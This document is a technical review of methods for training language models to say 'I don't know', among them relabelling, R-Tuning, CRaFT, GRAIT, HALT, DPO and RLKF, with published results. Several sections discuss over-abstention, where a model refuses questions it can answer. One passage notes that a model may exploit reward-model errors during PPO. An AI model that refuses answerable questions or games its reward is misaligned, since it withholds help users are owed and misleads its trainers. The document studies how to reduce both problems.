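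Whether a model answers correctly can also depend on the wording of the prompt. The MaybeKnown questions are ones where PaLM 2-S gave the right greedy answer with some prompts and not others. For example, when asked for the capital of Toledo District in Belize, it gave the right answer, Punta Gorda, with some prompts and Belmopan with others. A developer who uses one prompt will label these questions more or less by chance. *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026) applied the same grades with 20 prompts and found that 32% of its questions were MaybeKnown. Spreading ten samples over several prompts is therefore better than drawing them all from one.

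A model may also have stored a fact that it rarely produces. *Are LLMs Really Not Knowledgeable?* (2024) reports that Llama 3 8B's top answer was right for 17.2% of questions from the DBpedia database, but the right answer was among its top five candidates for 57.9%. In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) drew 1,000 answers from a model to each of about 1,700 questions. On 9% of the questions, none of those answers was right, yet a classifier trained on the model's internal states ranked the right answer above every wrong one. *On the Tip of the Tongue* (2026) tests for such facts more simply, by supplying the first word fragment of the answer and letting the model complete it.

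For abstention training, questions about these facts should still be labeled unknown. The user sees only the model's answers, and if those are nearly always wrong, "I don't know" is the better reply. The label becomes wrong only if further training makes the fact easier to recall.

### Labels that go out of date

Fine-tuning changes which questions a model can answer, but the labels still describe the model as it was before. In *Utilize the Flow before Stepping into the Same River Twice*, Zhu, Ma and colleagues (2024) measured this change by briefly training Llama 3 8B on questions it already answered well and then testing it again. On MMLU, the model had at first given the right option a probability below 0.5 on 5,175 questions. That probability rose on 63% to 69% of them, depending on the amount of training. On TriviaQA, the share of the model's answers that were right rose on only 12%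 to 23% of the questions where it had started below one half.

The MMLU figure exaggerates the problem. It includes any rise in probability, however small, so random drift alone could produce a rise on about half the questions. Many of the probabilities that rose may also have stayed below the cut-off. Even so, the model becomes able to answer some questions labelled "I don't know", which Zhu and colleagues identify as a cause of over-abstention. They discard unknown questions whose success rate rises during the brief training.

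Labels can also be wrong in the other direction, because a model can lose facts it knew before fine-tuning. In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, ordinary fine-tuning reduced accuracy on HighlyKnown facts outside the training data by about 13 points, to around 80%. Training only on facts the model already knew kept accuracy at about 95%.

Outdated labels may also explain a result from Wei and colleagues. They added a reward for abstaining on questions that their 256-sample check had marked unknown. The model's score, the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, fell from 25.6 to 23.2. They think the fixed labels stopped matching what the model knew as it trained. A developer can repeat the labelling part-way through a long training run.

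### Choosing a cut-off and a mix

The probability p in the labelling table is the same as in the answering threshold, so the penalty for a wrong answer can help set the cut-off. A sensible requirement is five right answers out of ten when the penalty is 1, and nine out of ten when it is 9.

Ten samples are enough in the first case because mistakes near the cut-off lose few points. Answering a question with a 40% chance of being right loses 0.2 points on average. In the second case, a question with a 70% chance of being right still passes the nine-out-of-ten rule 15% of the time, and answering it loses 2 points on average. More samples are worthwhile when wrong answers lose many points. The 256-sample rule suits a developer who mainly wants to keep the model from abstaining too often and can tolerate many wrong answers.

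The samples should also resemble the answers users will receive. Cheng and colleagues sampled at a temperature of 1, which makes answers fairly random, but tested most of their models on greedy answers, which use the most likely token at each step. A question may fail a rule that requires all ten samples to be correct even though the model's greedy answer is right.

Cheng and colleagues varied their cut-off from one right answer in ten to all ten. Higher cut-offs made the fine-tuned model abstain more and give fewer right answers, but raised the share of replies that were right answers or abstentions on questions labelled unknown. But the test labels come from the same procedure, so part of that rise may be only because more abstentions counted as correct.

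Raising the cut-off also puts more "I don't know" examples into the training data, so this experiment can't separate the effect of the labels from the effect of the mix of examples. Zhu and colleagues used four unknown questions for every known one, and Zhang and colleagues' entropy variant used equal numbers of each, but neither compared different ratios.

Gekhman, Yona and colleagues varied the share of unknown questions from none to all in a dataset of constant size. They trained the model to give the reference answers to these questions instead of "I don't know", so their results show the harm done when a lenient rule counts unknown questions as known. Accuracy on new questions fell as the share of unknown questions grew, especially after long training. A model trained only on unknown questions until it had memorised them got 56% of HighlyKnown test questions right, compared with 96%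 when they stopped training early. Cheng and colleagues use one of the model's own correct answers as the target, which at least avoids teaching it an answer it never produces.

The choice of known questions also affects accuracy. Gekhman, Yona and colleagues measured a test accuracy of 40.5% after training only on HighlyKnown questions and 43.6% after training only on MaybeKnown ones, mostly because the model did better on other MaybeKnown questions. An all-ten rule turns many MaybeKnown questions into "I don't know" examples. Unless errors are very harmful, a developer should keep some of these questions labeled as known, then try two or three ratios of known to unknown questions and compare the error rate and over-abstention on questions outside the training set.

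## Supervised fine-tuning on relabelled questions

The simplest way to use the labels is supervised fine-tuning on the relabelled questions. Researchers call this refusal-aware tuning, although it teaches models to abstain rather than refuse. The argument for it starts with how ordinary fine-tuning affects a model that doesn't know some of the answers.

### Why fine-tuning can teach guessing

In ordinary fine-tuning, every question comes with its correct answer, whether or not the model has the fact. If it does, it can use the fact to predict the answer. If it doesn't, and it hasn't yet memorised the example, the best it can do is learn what answers to such questions usually look like. Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, call this a "blind guess". It is the single distribution of responses, P, that gives the lowest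 total loss on the unfamiliar training examples:

blind guess = the P that minimises Σ loss(P, sᵢ)

Here sᵢ is the target for unfamiliar example i. In supervised fine-tuning, the solution is the mix of targets in those examples. The model therefore learns to produce plausible names and dates if the targets are names and dates, and to abstain if they are all "I don't know".

Kang and colleagues tested this on Llama 2 7B by changing only the unfamiliar examples. In one multiple-choice training set, the correct answer was B for half of these examples and C for the other half. As test questions became less familiar, the model's predictions moved towards an even split between B and C. The predictions of a model trained with all four options in equal numbers moved towards a quarter each.

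Two models were trained on trivia with the same number of "I don't know" targets. The first had these targets on unfamiliar questions, and it abstained more as questions became less familiar. The second had them on random questions, and its abstention did not vary with familiarity. The effect of relabelling therefore depends on which questions get the new target, and a developer who chooses them carelessly may only teach the model to abstain at random.

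The same reasoning applies to rewards. Kang and colleagues gave 2 points for a right answer and −3 for a wrong one, so a random guess among four options averages −1.75 points. On unfamiliar questions, the model guessed when abstaining also earned −3 points, but abstained when doing so earned 0.

For long answers, a reward model scored replies in place of a human. A reward model trained on GPT-3.5's texts overrated unfamiliar claims, but one trained on Llama 2's own drafts, whose unfamiliar claims were mostly false, did not. Switching to the second reward model raised the share of true facts from 53% to 64% in biographies and from 54% to 80% in plot summaries.

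Gekhman, Yona and colleagues trained PaLM 2-S until it memorised the new facts. It learned unknown facts much more slowly than known ones. When they stopped at the best accuracy on held-out questions, after 5 to 10 passes through the data, the model had learned most of the known examples and few of the unknown ones. Training without the unknown examples gave almost the same accuracy at that point. After 50 passes, the model had memorised all the examples, and the unknown ones clearly reduced its accuracy.

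The harm was roughly linear. Test accuracy fell by about 0.8 points for every tenth of the training set that consisted of memorised unknown facts, and rose by about 0.7 points for every tenth that consisted of learned known facts. The effect extended to other kinds of question at less than half the strength. For example, memorising where obscure places are located could make the model worse at naming the founders of companies.

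Gekhman, Yona and colleagues used only one model, but later results mostly agree. *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* found the 13-point loss on well-known facts described earlier. Zhu, Ma and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on ordinary TriviaQA answers, and its correct answers fell from 66.8% to 55.0%. On MMLU, though, the same procedure raised them from 66.8% to 69.5%, perhaps because learning to output an option letter requires memorising fewer new facts.

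Gekhman, Yona and colleagues also tried relabelling, on a training set that was half known and half unknown.

| Targets for unknown questions | Length of training | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | Stopped early | 43% | 57% | 0% |
| Correct answers | 50 passes | 39% | 61% | 0% |
| "I don't know" | Stopped early | 36% | 22% | 41% |
| "I don't know" | 50 passes | 34% | 21% | 44% |

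Relabelling avoided about 35 wrong answers per hundred questions but also lost a net 7 right ones. It also made long training much less harmful, because the model no longer had unknown facts to memorise.

### R-Tuning step by step

Zhang and colleagues developed R-Tuning, which most later work uses as its baseline. They split the training questions into certain and uncertain sets with the single-answer check described earlier, then build the targets in one of two ways. For example, one question asks where Blaine Willenborg was born, and the reference answer is Miami.

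| Form | Target if the model was right | Target if the model was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Appending | Miami. [check question] I am sure. | Miami. [check question] I am unsure. |
| Replacing | Miami. | It is not known. |

The check question has fixed wording and asks whether the model is sure it answered accurately from its internal knowledge. In the replacing form, the targets that express doubt use one of 16 phrases, such as "The answer is uncertain."

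Training uses the standard loss,

loss = −(1/T) Σ log P(tᵢ | t₁, …, tᵢ₋₁),

where each tᵢ is a word fragment and T is their number. The sum covers the answer and the statement of certainty but leaves out the question, so the model learns to produce the reply and not to imitate the person asking.

Zhang and colleagues prefer appending, because replacing discards the reference answers to unknown questions and yields either an answer or an expression of doubt, not both. But appending still trains the model to write "Miami" when it doesn't have that fact, which Gekhman, Yona and colleagues found harmful. Zhang and colleagues made only one pass through the data, so their models probably memorised little. A developer who trains for longer has more reason to replace the answers.

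At test time, the model answers the question, then receives the check question and the words "I am" and completes the sentence. Zhang and colleagues compute a confidence score by combining the probabilities of the answer and the completion, using fixed weights. A developer can withhold answers that score below a chosen cut-off.

They evaluate these scores by average precision. This metric ranks a model's answers from most to least confident, calculates the share of answers that are right up to and including each right answer, and averages those shares. If two right answers rank above two wrong ones, the average precision is 100%. If the order is right, wrong, right, wrong, the shares are 1 and 2/3, which average to 83%. Average precision shows how well a model ranks its answers, but it also rises with accuracy and doesn't show how often the model should abstain.

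On test questions from the same subjects as the training data, the gains over ordinary fine-tuning were mostly small. On ParaRel, average precision rose by 0.3 to 0.4 points for models with 3, 7 and 13 billion weights. On MMLU, it rose by less than a point for the two smaller models, and from 51.9% to 68.9% for the largest. That last gain is partly due to a poor baseline, since the largest model scored lower than the middle one after ordinary fine-tuning.

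Models trained on entropy labels did better than sampling ten answers from an ordinarily fine-tuned model at test time and using their agreement as confidence, which takes more compute. For the largest model, average precision on ParaRel was 95.4% with entropy labels and 89.4% with sampling. Agreement among ten samples can take only ten values, so many answers tie, which may account for some of the gap.

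The replacing form is easier to evaluate because the model itself either answers or declines. The next table gives results for the 13-billion-parameter model, calculated from its coverage and its accuracy on the questions it answered. L is the penalty for a wrong answer.

| Test | Training | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Score, L = 1 | Score, L = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ParaRel | Ordinary | 66.5% | 33.5% | 0% | 33 | −34 |
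| ParaRel | Replacing | 38.3% | 5.7% | 56.0% | 33 | 21 |
| MMLU | Ordinary | 43.0% | 57.0% | 0% | −14 | −128 |
| MMLU | Replacing | 24.4% | 18.1% | 57.5% | 6 | −30 |

On ParaRel, the relabelled model loses about one right answer for each wrong one it avoids. This doesn't improve the score at a penalty of 1, but improves it a lot at a penalty of 3. On MMLU, relabelling helps at both penalties, but always abstaining would still score higher at a penalty of 3.

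The tuned model tended to answer questions that the original model had got right. On ParaRel, the original model was right on 42% of all the test questions, but on 79% of those that the tuned model answered.

### Training on degrees of knowledge

R-Tuning treats a question the model narrowly fails the same as one it could never answer. In *Alignment for Honesty*, Yang, Chern and colleagues (2023) compared this kind of training with two methods that give the model more detail. They sampled ten answers from Llama 2 13B Chat for each of 8,000 TriviaQA questions and built three kinds of training target.

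If any of the model's ten answers to a question is correct, absolute training uses one of the correct answers as the training example. Otherwise, it uses an apology for being unable to answer. Confidence training uses the same labels but starts each correct answer with the model's success rate, either as a number ("I'm about 90% confident") or in words. Multi-sample training makes a separate example from each of the ten answers, replacing the wrong ones with the apology. If the model was right three times out of ten, it trains on three correct answers and seven apologies.

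In the table, "caught" is the share of abstentions among questions that neither the original nor the tuned model answered correctly.

| Method | Caught | Over-abstention | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 0% | 0% | 73.7% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 0% | 0% | 71.5% |
| Prompt only | 33.8% | 12.5% | 64.7% |
| Absolute | 47.7% | 9.9% | 71.3% |
| Confidence, as a number | 61.1% | 12.4% | 69.8% |
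| Confidence, in words | 58.9% | 10.7% | 73.3% |
| Multi-sample | 67.7% | 15.9% | 68.9% |

All the trained versions caught more errors than the prompt did, and most of them also abstained less on questions the original model could answer. The accuracy column slightly overstates their performance because it counts replies that express doubt as correct if they contain the right answer.

Confidence training gives cleaner evidence that degrees of knowledge help, because it divides questions into known and unknown in the same way as absolute training. Having the model state its confidence in words caught 11 percentage points more of the errors than absolute training did, while over-abstention rose by less than one point.

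Multi-sample training also raises the cut-off for answering. Yang and colleagues tested with the model's most probable reply, so a model that had learned the proportions exactly would abstain whenever fewer than about half of its sampled answers were right. The cut-off for absolute training was one in ten. The higher cut-off must account for some of the extra abstention, and having ten times as many training examples may account for some too.

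On 1,000 questions about scientific papers published after the model's training, the model abstained on 34% after absolute training and on 80% to 87% after the other versions of the training. On 1,000 questions that the original model answered perfectly, the trained versions kept 96% to 97% accuracy, while ordinary fine-tuning reduced it to 88%. The training did little harm to other tasks. GPT-4 rated the replies to general requests at 8.62 out of 10 before training, 8.61 after training with confidence expressed in words and 8.56 after multi-sample training.

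### Why relabelling causes over-abstention

Relabelling can reduce the number of correct answers far more than this, as it did when Cheng and colleagues trained Llama 2 7B. Zhu, Ma and colleagues attribute such losses to two conflicts in the training data and propose a method called CRaFT to reduce them.

One problem, called a static conflict, occurs when the model represents two questions similarly but their labels are opposite. These internal representations are the lists of numbers the model computes while processing a question. Comparing them showed that, in plain relabelled data, many unknown questions had a near-identical neighbour among the known ones. If the model learns to abstain on one question in such a pair, it tends to abstain on the other too.

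Similar questions can easily get opposite labels. If a model gives option B a probability of 0.6 on two similar questions, and the answer key says B for one and C for the other, a rule based on correctness labels the first known and the second unknown, although nothing in the model's state distinguishes them. Zhu, Ma and colleagues therefore also consider certainty, which doesn't depend on the answer key. They measure it by entropy over the options for multiple-choice questions, and by the average similarity of ten sampled answers for open questions.

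A dynamic conflict is an outdated label of the kind described earlier, which CRaFT detects with a short trial run of training.

The full method has four steps:

1. Measure the model's correctness and certainty on every question.
2. Carry out the trial run and measure correctness again.
3. Discard the unknown questions on which correctness did not fall.
4. Of the rest, keep the known questions with the highest certainty and the unknown ones with the lowest, then fine-tune the original model on them.

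The last step removes questions that the model gets wrong with high certainty. This makes the data more consistent, but leaves few examples that train the model to abstain on the questions where it is most confidently wrong.

*GRAIT* (Zhu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) selects the examples by their gradients instead. An example's gradient describes how training on it would change the model's weights. If the gradients of two examples point in similar directions, training on one also lowers the loss on the other. GRAIT averages the gradients of all the "I don't know" examples, then keeps the examples whose gradients align most closely with that average.

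It then weights each of the examples it has kept. Let g be the example's gradient, u the average gradient for saying "I don't know" to unknown questions, and k the average for saying it to known ones. The method computes a score

s = g · (u − k)

and gives the example a weight proportional to exp(s/0.05). The score is high if training on the example encourages abstention on unknown questions more than on known ones. The weights multiply the loss on the "I don't know" examples, and the known examples keep a weight of 1.

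The next table compares the methods on Llama 3 8B. Each cell gives the percentages of right and wrong answers. The MMLU runs all used LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that needs fewer computing resources because it trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged.

| Method | MMLU | TriviaQA, all weights trained | TriviaQA, LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 66.8 / 33.1 | 66.8 / 33.2 | 66.8 / 33.2 |
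| Prompt only | 50.0 / 17.0 | 53.9 / 20.8 | 53.9 / 20.8 |
| Plain relabelling | 63.9 / 21.6 | 45.4 / 13.2 | 56.6 / 28.3 |
| CRaFT | 53.3 / 9.6 | 43.5 / 10.9 | 57.8 / 27.7 |
| GRAIT | 50.4 / 6.9 | not tested | 55.3 / 18.3 |

Both methods are meant to reduce over-abstention, but they usually give fewer right answers than plain relabelling. However, they avoid more wrong answers for each right answer they lose. On MMLU, GRAIT gives about as many right answers as a prompt that permits abstention, but less than half as many wrong ones.

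Whether the exchange is worthwhile depends on the penalty. Both papers rank models by a Truthful Helpfulness Score, which works out as

right − wrong × (c/w),

where c and w are the original model's shares of right and wrong answers. This is the familiar scoring rule with a penalty of c/w, or about 2 for Llama 3 on both tests. On MMLU, plain relabelling scores 20.4, CRaFT 34.0 and GRAIT 36.4. With a penalty of 1 instead, CRaFT and GRAIT are level at about 44 points. On TriviaQA with all weights trained, both plain relabelling and CRaFT then score slightly below the original model, which never abstains.

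GRAIT scored higher than CRaFT on TriviaQA when both used LoRA. Training all the weights raised CRaFT's score to 21.5, above GRAIT's 18.5 with LoRA. How many weights a developer trains can therefore matter more than which examples they choose, so both are worth testing.

Most of GRAIT's benefit comes from selection, without which the results were close to those of plain relabelling. Removing the weighting, the part meant to limit over-abstention, lowered right answers on MMLU by only 0.8 points and left errors about the same. Zhu, Jiang and colleagues found a correlation of 0.89 between an example's effect on unknown questions and its effect on known ones, and concluded that training can reduce over-abstention but not eliminate it.

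The choice of known examples had an equally large effect. GRAIT uses those with the highest success rates. When Zhu, Jiang and colleagues picked known examples at random instead, right answers on MMLU rose from 50.4% to 61.4%, but wrong answers rose from 6.9% to 20.5%. They treat this as a failure. Random selection would score lower than GRAIT at a penalty of 2 per wrong answer, but higher at a penalty of 0.5.

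### Answering the part the model can get right

A model may know only six of the ten facts in a biography. Replacing the whole reply with "I don't know" would discard those six, while training on the reference text would teach the model to invent the other four. Kang and colleagues thought suitable targets for long answers would be expensive to collect, so they turned to reinforcement learning. *High Accuracy, Less Talk (HALT)* (Franzmeyer, Sravankumar and colleagues, 2026) builds the targets automatically from the model's own drafts.

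The pretrained model is shown four worked examples and asked for a draft. The draft is split into single facts, reasoning steps or lines of code, and a larger model, Llama 3 405B, checks each one against a reference. In a biography, where each fact stands alone, the false ones are deleted. In maths, medicine and coding, where later steps are treated as depending on earlier ones, the draft is cut at the first error and "Unsure from here" is added. For example, if a geometry solution goes wrong in its fourth line, the training target is the three correct lines followed by that phrase.

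The checker made few mistakes on biographies, misjudging an average of 0.27 out of 9.6 facts per reply in a hand-labelled sample. It was less accurate on code, where it misplaced the first error by an average of 1.1 lines out of 7.9.

Franzmeyer and colleagues set how cautious the model should be by sampling five drafts and ranking them by correctness. The lower the rank of the draft used to build the training target, the more cautious the model becomes. For a biography of Daniel the Stylite, the most cautious setting kept only his date of death, while the least cautious kept four facts. The very worst drafts are unusable because training on them could produce a model that makes almost no claims and gets those wrong.

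With the cautious setting, a Llama 3 70B model trained on all four subjects got 87% of its fragments right, compared with 51% after ordinary fine-tuning. However, its answers contained 25% of the fragments needed for full answers, compared with 47% for the ordinary model. If these averages held for every question, a question needing 100 fragments would get about 25 right and 4 wrong ones from the cautious model, and 47 right and 45 wrong ones from the ordinary model.

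The next table compares the 70B model's results after training on one subject at a time. F1 is the harmonic mean of correctness and completeness, so it is high only when both are. All-or-nothing abstention follows the method of Cheng and colleagues.

| Training | Biographies | Maths | Medicine | Coding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.26 | 0.68 | 0.80 | 0.44 |
| All-or-nothing abstention | 0.28 | 0.53 | 0.75 | 0.19 |
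| HALT | 0.33 | 0.68 | 0.81 | 0.41 |

Partial answers clearly beat all-or-nothing abstention in maths and coding, where a model can often write several good steps towards a solution it can't finish. HALT clearly beats ordinary fine-tuning in F1 only on biographies. Its main benefit is the choice it offers between correctness and completeness, which F1 doesn't measure.

An incomplete program is often of little use, so Franzmeyer and colleagues also trained a version that writes the full reply and marks the doubtful parts as uncertain. Its replies were about as complete as an ordinary model's, and the unmarked parts were about as correct as HALT's replies.

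The biography questions include an instruction to list only facts the model is certain of, and to write "Unsure from here" when it can't continue. The trained behaviour may therefore depend on that instruction, as in the prompt-dependent training described earlier.

### When to start with relabelling

Relabelling is a good first choice when a developer has the model's weights, several thousand questions with short, checkable answers, and a fairly high and stable penalty for errors. Training takes little compute. Franzmeyer and colleagues fine-tuned models with 7 to 9 billion weights in five to six hours on one graphics processor. Labelling can take more. Gekhman, Yona and colleagues needed over 15 million model calls to grade their questions, although ten answers per question would require far fewer.

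Supervised fine-tuning on a small relabelled set is also useful before reinforcement learning if the model almost never abstains, because it can get the model to produce some abstentions to reward.

When the penalty is 1 or less, the gains are small or absent on some tests, and a prompt or no abstention at all may work as well. Relabelling is also a poor fit for a product whose users need different thresholds, because each threshold produces a separate set of targets and usually a separate model. A confidence score like R-Tuning's avoids this problem, but only if someone applies a threshold to it.

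Long training on many tasks is another reason to choose a different method, because the labels go out of date. A lack of reference answers is also a reason, because errors the model makes consistently then go undetected.

For a first attempt, the results support replacing the answers to unknown questions, using the model's own correct answers for the known ones, and stopping training early. Stating confidence in words is worth adding if the product can display it. CRaFT and GRAIT are worth the extra work mainly when errors have serious consequences, and the developer should compare them with plain relabelling at the same coverage.

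## Preference training that ranks "I don't know" above wrong answers

Supervised fine-tuning on relabelled questions gives the model one good reply to imitate for each question. Preference training uses a pair of replies, one preferred and one rejected, so a developer can train the model to rank a correct answer first, "I don't know" second and a wrong answer last. Each pair contains two adjacent replies from that ranking, and the question's label determines which two.

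| Question | Preferred reply | Rejected reply |
|---|---|---|
| Known | A correct answer | "I don't know" |
| Unknown | "I don't know" | A wrong answer from the model |

Developers also use such pairs for models that are given documents or tools. *DB3 Team's Solution For Meta KDD Cup' 25* (2025) describes a competition entry that used both rows of the table and counted a question as unknown if the search system and model together got it wrong. *The Reasoning Trap* (2025) ranks abstention higher when a tool the model needs is missing, and correct use of the tool higher when it is available. *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention* (2026) ranks abstention higher whenever a legal question cannot be answered from the supplied documents.

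### The DPO loss

Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafael Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, trains the model directly on the pairs. For a preferred reply w and a rejected reply l, the loss is

loss = −log σ(β × [log(π(w)/π₀(w)) − log(π(l)/π₀(l))])

π is the probability that the model in training gives to a reply, and π₀ is the probability from the reference model, a frozen copy made before this training. The logarithms are natural, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. The constant β sets how far the model has to move from the reference model to lower the loss by a given amount, with a smaller β requiring a larger move.

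Suppose a model doesn't know where Blaine Willenborg was born and tends to reply "Dallas". The next table uses invented probabilities and a β of 0.1.

| | "I don't know" | "Dallas" | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.69 |
| Outcome A | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.61 |
| Outcome B | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.58 |

Before training, both ratios are 1, so the bracket is 0 and the loss is −log 0.5, or 0.69. In outcome A, "I don't know" is three times as likely as before and "Dallas" half as likely. The bracket is log 3 − log 0.5, or 1.79. Multiplying by β gives 0.18, applying σ gives 0.545, and the loss is −log 0.545, or 0.61.

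Outcome B has a lower loss, although the model abstains half as often as at the start. The loss depends only on how the likelihoods of the two replies change relative to each other, so both can become rarer while other replies, including other wrong answers, take up the remaining 93%. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) describes one remedy, an extra term that keeps the preferred reply from becoming less likely. Another is to add a small amount of ordinary supervised loss on the preferred reply.

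### Why known questions need pairs too

If every preference pair comes from a question the model can't answer, "I don't know" is always the preferred reply. The model can then lower the loss by abstaining more on every question, without learning which ones it can answer. Adding pairs from questions it can answer, with the correct answer preferred over "I don't know", raises the loss for a model that abstains on everything.

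Suppose a share k of the pairs come from known questions, and the model cannot tell these from the unknown ones. The best it can do is multiply the odds of answering over abstaining by the same factor everywhere. The factor that minimises the DPO loss is

(k/(1 − k))^(1/β)

With equal numbers of each kind of pair, the factor is 1 and a blanket shift gains nothing. With 40% known pairs and a β of 0.1, the factor is (2/3)¹⁰, so the model's odds of answering rather than abstaining would be divided by about 58. With no known pairs, the factor is zero. Training usually stops well before the model shifts this far, and a model that can partly separate the two groups will shift less. Even so, a modest imbalance in the pairs can push a model strongly towards answering or abstaining.

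### Scoring replies with a reward model

The older way to use preference pairs is to train a separate reward model, which gives each reply a score r. Its loss for a pair is

loss = −log σ(r(w) − r(l))

The language model then writes new replies to the training questions, and the reward model scores them. The proximal policy optimisation (PPO) algorithm makes high-scoring replies more likely, while limiting the size of each update and penalising movement away from the starting model.

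DPO learns from stored replies, while PPO learns from replies the model writes during training, so PPO can correct mistakes that appear along the way. The reward model can also score replies to questions that have no reference answer. However, PPO takes more computing power, and the language model may learn to exploit errors in the reward model. A developer can also use best-of-n sampling, which leaves the language model unchanged, samples several replies to each question and keeps the one with the highest score.

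### Six methods on the same labels

Cheng and colleagues compared six ways of making Llama 2 7B Chat abstain. Their Idk ("I don't know") dataset uses the strict ten-out-of-ten test described earlier. It has 78,899 TriviaQA questions for training, 8,763 for validation and 11,313 for testing. The target reply for an unknown question is a fixed sentence that begins "This question is beyond the scope of my knowledge".

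For DPO, the researchers fine-tuned the model on half of the training data, sampled its replies to the other half, and built both kinds of preference pair from those replies. They built pairs the same way to train a reward model, which they used for PPO and for choosing the best of ten samples.

The sixth method, hindsight instruction relabelling, is supervised fine-tuning on eleven versions of the dataset combined. Ten versions use different cut-offs, from one right answer in ten to all ten, and in the eleventh every target is an abstention. An instruction before each question states that version's confidence level, so a user can later make the model more or less cautious by changing the number.

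The table gives percentages of all test questions. The truthful rate adds right answers to abstentions on unknown questions. The last row is calculated from the labels.

| Method | TriviaQA: right | Abstained on unknown | Truthful rate | Natural Questions: right | Abstained on unknown | Truthful rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt only | 37.4 | 29.6 | 66.9 | 19.8 | 41.7 | 61.5 |
| Supervised | 28.6 | 46.2 | 74.8 | 15.9 | 54.0 | 69.9 |
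| DPO | 39.3 | 38.6 | 77.9 | 20.9 | 45.6 | 66.5 |
| PPO | 35.9 | 40.6 | 76.5 | 23.1 | 42.1 | 65.2 |
| Best of ten | 38.4 | 40.6 | 79.0 | 20.6 | 47.4 | 68.0 |
| Hindsight relabelling | 27.4 | 48.6 | 75.9 | 15.4 | 56.9 | 72.3 |
| Always abstaining | 0 | 55.0 | 55.0 | 0 | 75.4 | 75.4 |

After supervised fine-tuning, the model abstained on 43% of the known TriviaQA questions. DPO recovered much of that loss, raising right answers by 10.7 points. Unlike supervised fine-tuning, it both gave more right answers than the prompt did and abstained on more unknown questions. This is probably because the known pairs directly lower the probability of "I don't know" on questions the model can answer, whereas supervised fine-tuning only raises the probability of the right answer.

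DPO also answered more unknown questions than supervised fine-tuning did, 16.4% of the whole test compared with 8.8%. Some of those answers were probably right, since a question the model gets right nine times in ten still counts as unknown. If all 7.6 points of extra answers were wrong, DPO would beat supervised fine-tuning at a penalty of 1 but lose to it at a penalty of 3, because the 10.7 points of right answers would then offset at most 3.6 points of additional errors.

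Best-of-ten sampling had the highest truthful rate on TriviaQA, but it generates ten replies to every question a user asks. PPO did slightly worse than DPO and ran on 32 GPUs instead of eight.

With DPO's loss alone, the truthful rate was 66.1%, below the prompt's rate. Adding the supervised loss with a weight of 0.01 raised it to 77.9%, because the model had sometimes failed to produce the fixed abstention sentence properly. Cheng and colleagues detect abstention by searching for that sentence, so some of the gap may come from garbled abstentions that they scored as wrong answers. But with labels that required only five right answers in ten, adding the supervised loss lowered the truthful rate from 74.3% to 72.4%.

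On Natural Questions, which the models had not trained on, supervised fine-tuning had a higher truthful rate than DPO, PPO or best-of-ten sampling. But the model did not know the answers to three-quarters of these questions, and always abstaining would have beaten every method. The ranking therefore mostly reflects how often each model abstains. On 8,857 questions about invented entities, the prompted model already abstained on 92%, and the other methods abstained on 93% to 99%.

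### Knowledge feedback

*Rejection Improves Reliability* (Xu, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) trains a reward model to rank correct answers above "I don't know", and "I don't know" above wrong answers. It calls the method reinforcement learning from knowledge feedback (RLKF). The feedback comes from checking the language model's own sampled answers, not from human raters.

| Sampled answers | Preferred reply | Rejected reply |
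|---|---|---|
| All right | A right answer | "I don't know" |
| Some right | A right answer | A wrong answer |
| None right | "I don't know" | A wrong answer |

The middle row keeps partly known questions out of the abstention pairs, whereas Cheng and colleagues would label them unknown. Without reference answers, Xu and colleagues rank answering above abstaining if more than half of the samples agree, and abstaining above answering if fewer do. This does not correct errors the model makes consistently.

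They first trained the reward model on general helpfulness data, then on these pairs, and used it to train Llama 2 7B Chat with PPO. Each cell below gives the percentages of right and wrong answers, calculated from their results. The model abstained on the remaining questions.

| Method | Arithmetic | GSM8K | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| No system prompt | 36.1 / 59.4 | 24.6 / 73.8 | 58.9 / 38.8 |
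| Cautious system prompt | 24.1 / 31.0 | 10.4 / 35.7 | 42.4 / 36.3 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 52.4 / 37.8 | 4.7 / 15.5 | not tested |
| PPO, helpfulness data only | 27.4 / 40.9 | 17.4 / 57.1 | 51.7 / 36.7 |
| RLKF | 31.9 / 11.9 | 17.0 / 40.4 | 50.1 / 18.1 |

On TriviaQA, RLKF reduced right answers by 8.8 points and wrong answers by 20.7 points compared with no system prompt. This improves the score when the penalty for a wrong answer is 1. When the penalty is 3, the score is just below that of always abstaining.

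The comparison with supervised fine-tuning is less clear. On arithmetic, the supervised model gave many more right answers but made three times as many errors. The extra right answers may come from practice, since its training targets included a correct solution to every problem that the original model had solved at least once in several tries. On GSM8K, the supervised model abstained on about 80% of questions, which Xu and colleagues attribute to overfitting. However, it had trained only on arithmetic, while RLKF also used GSM8K questions without their answers.

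RLKF made abstention more selective. With the cautious system prompt, Llama 2 abstained at similar rates on easy and hard arithmetic. After training, it abstained less on addition, subtraction and small numbers, and more on multiplication and division.

### Why ordinary preference training can suppress abstention

Human raters usually judge how helpful a reply looks, and they may not know whether it is true. They may therefore rate a fluent wrong answer above an honest "I don't know", and the reward model learns that preference.

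Xu and colleagues tested a reward model trained only on helpfulness data. The reward model preferred abstaining in 27% of pairs for GSM8K questions that Llama 2 could not answer, and preferred the answer in 95% of pairs for questions Llama 2 could answer. Adding their own arithmetic and GSM8K pairs to the training data raised the first figure to 65% but lowered the second to 71%.

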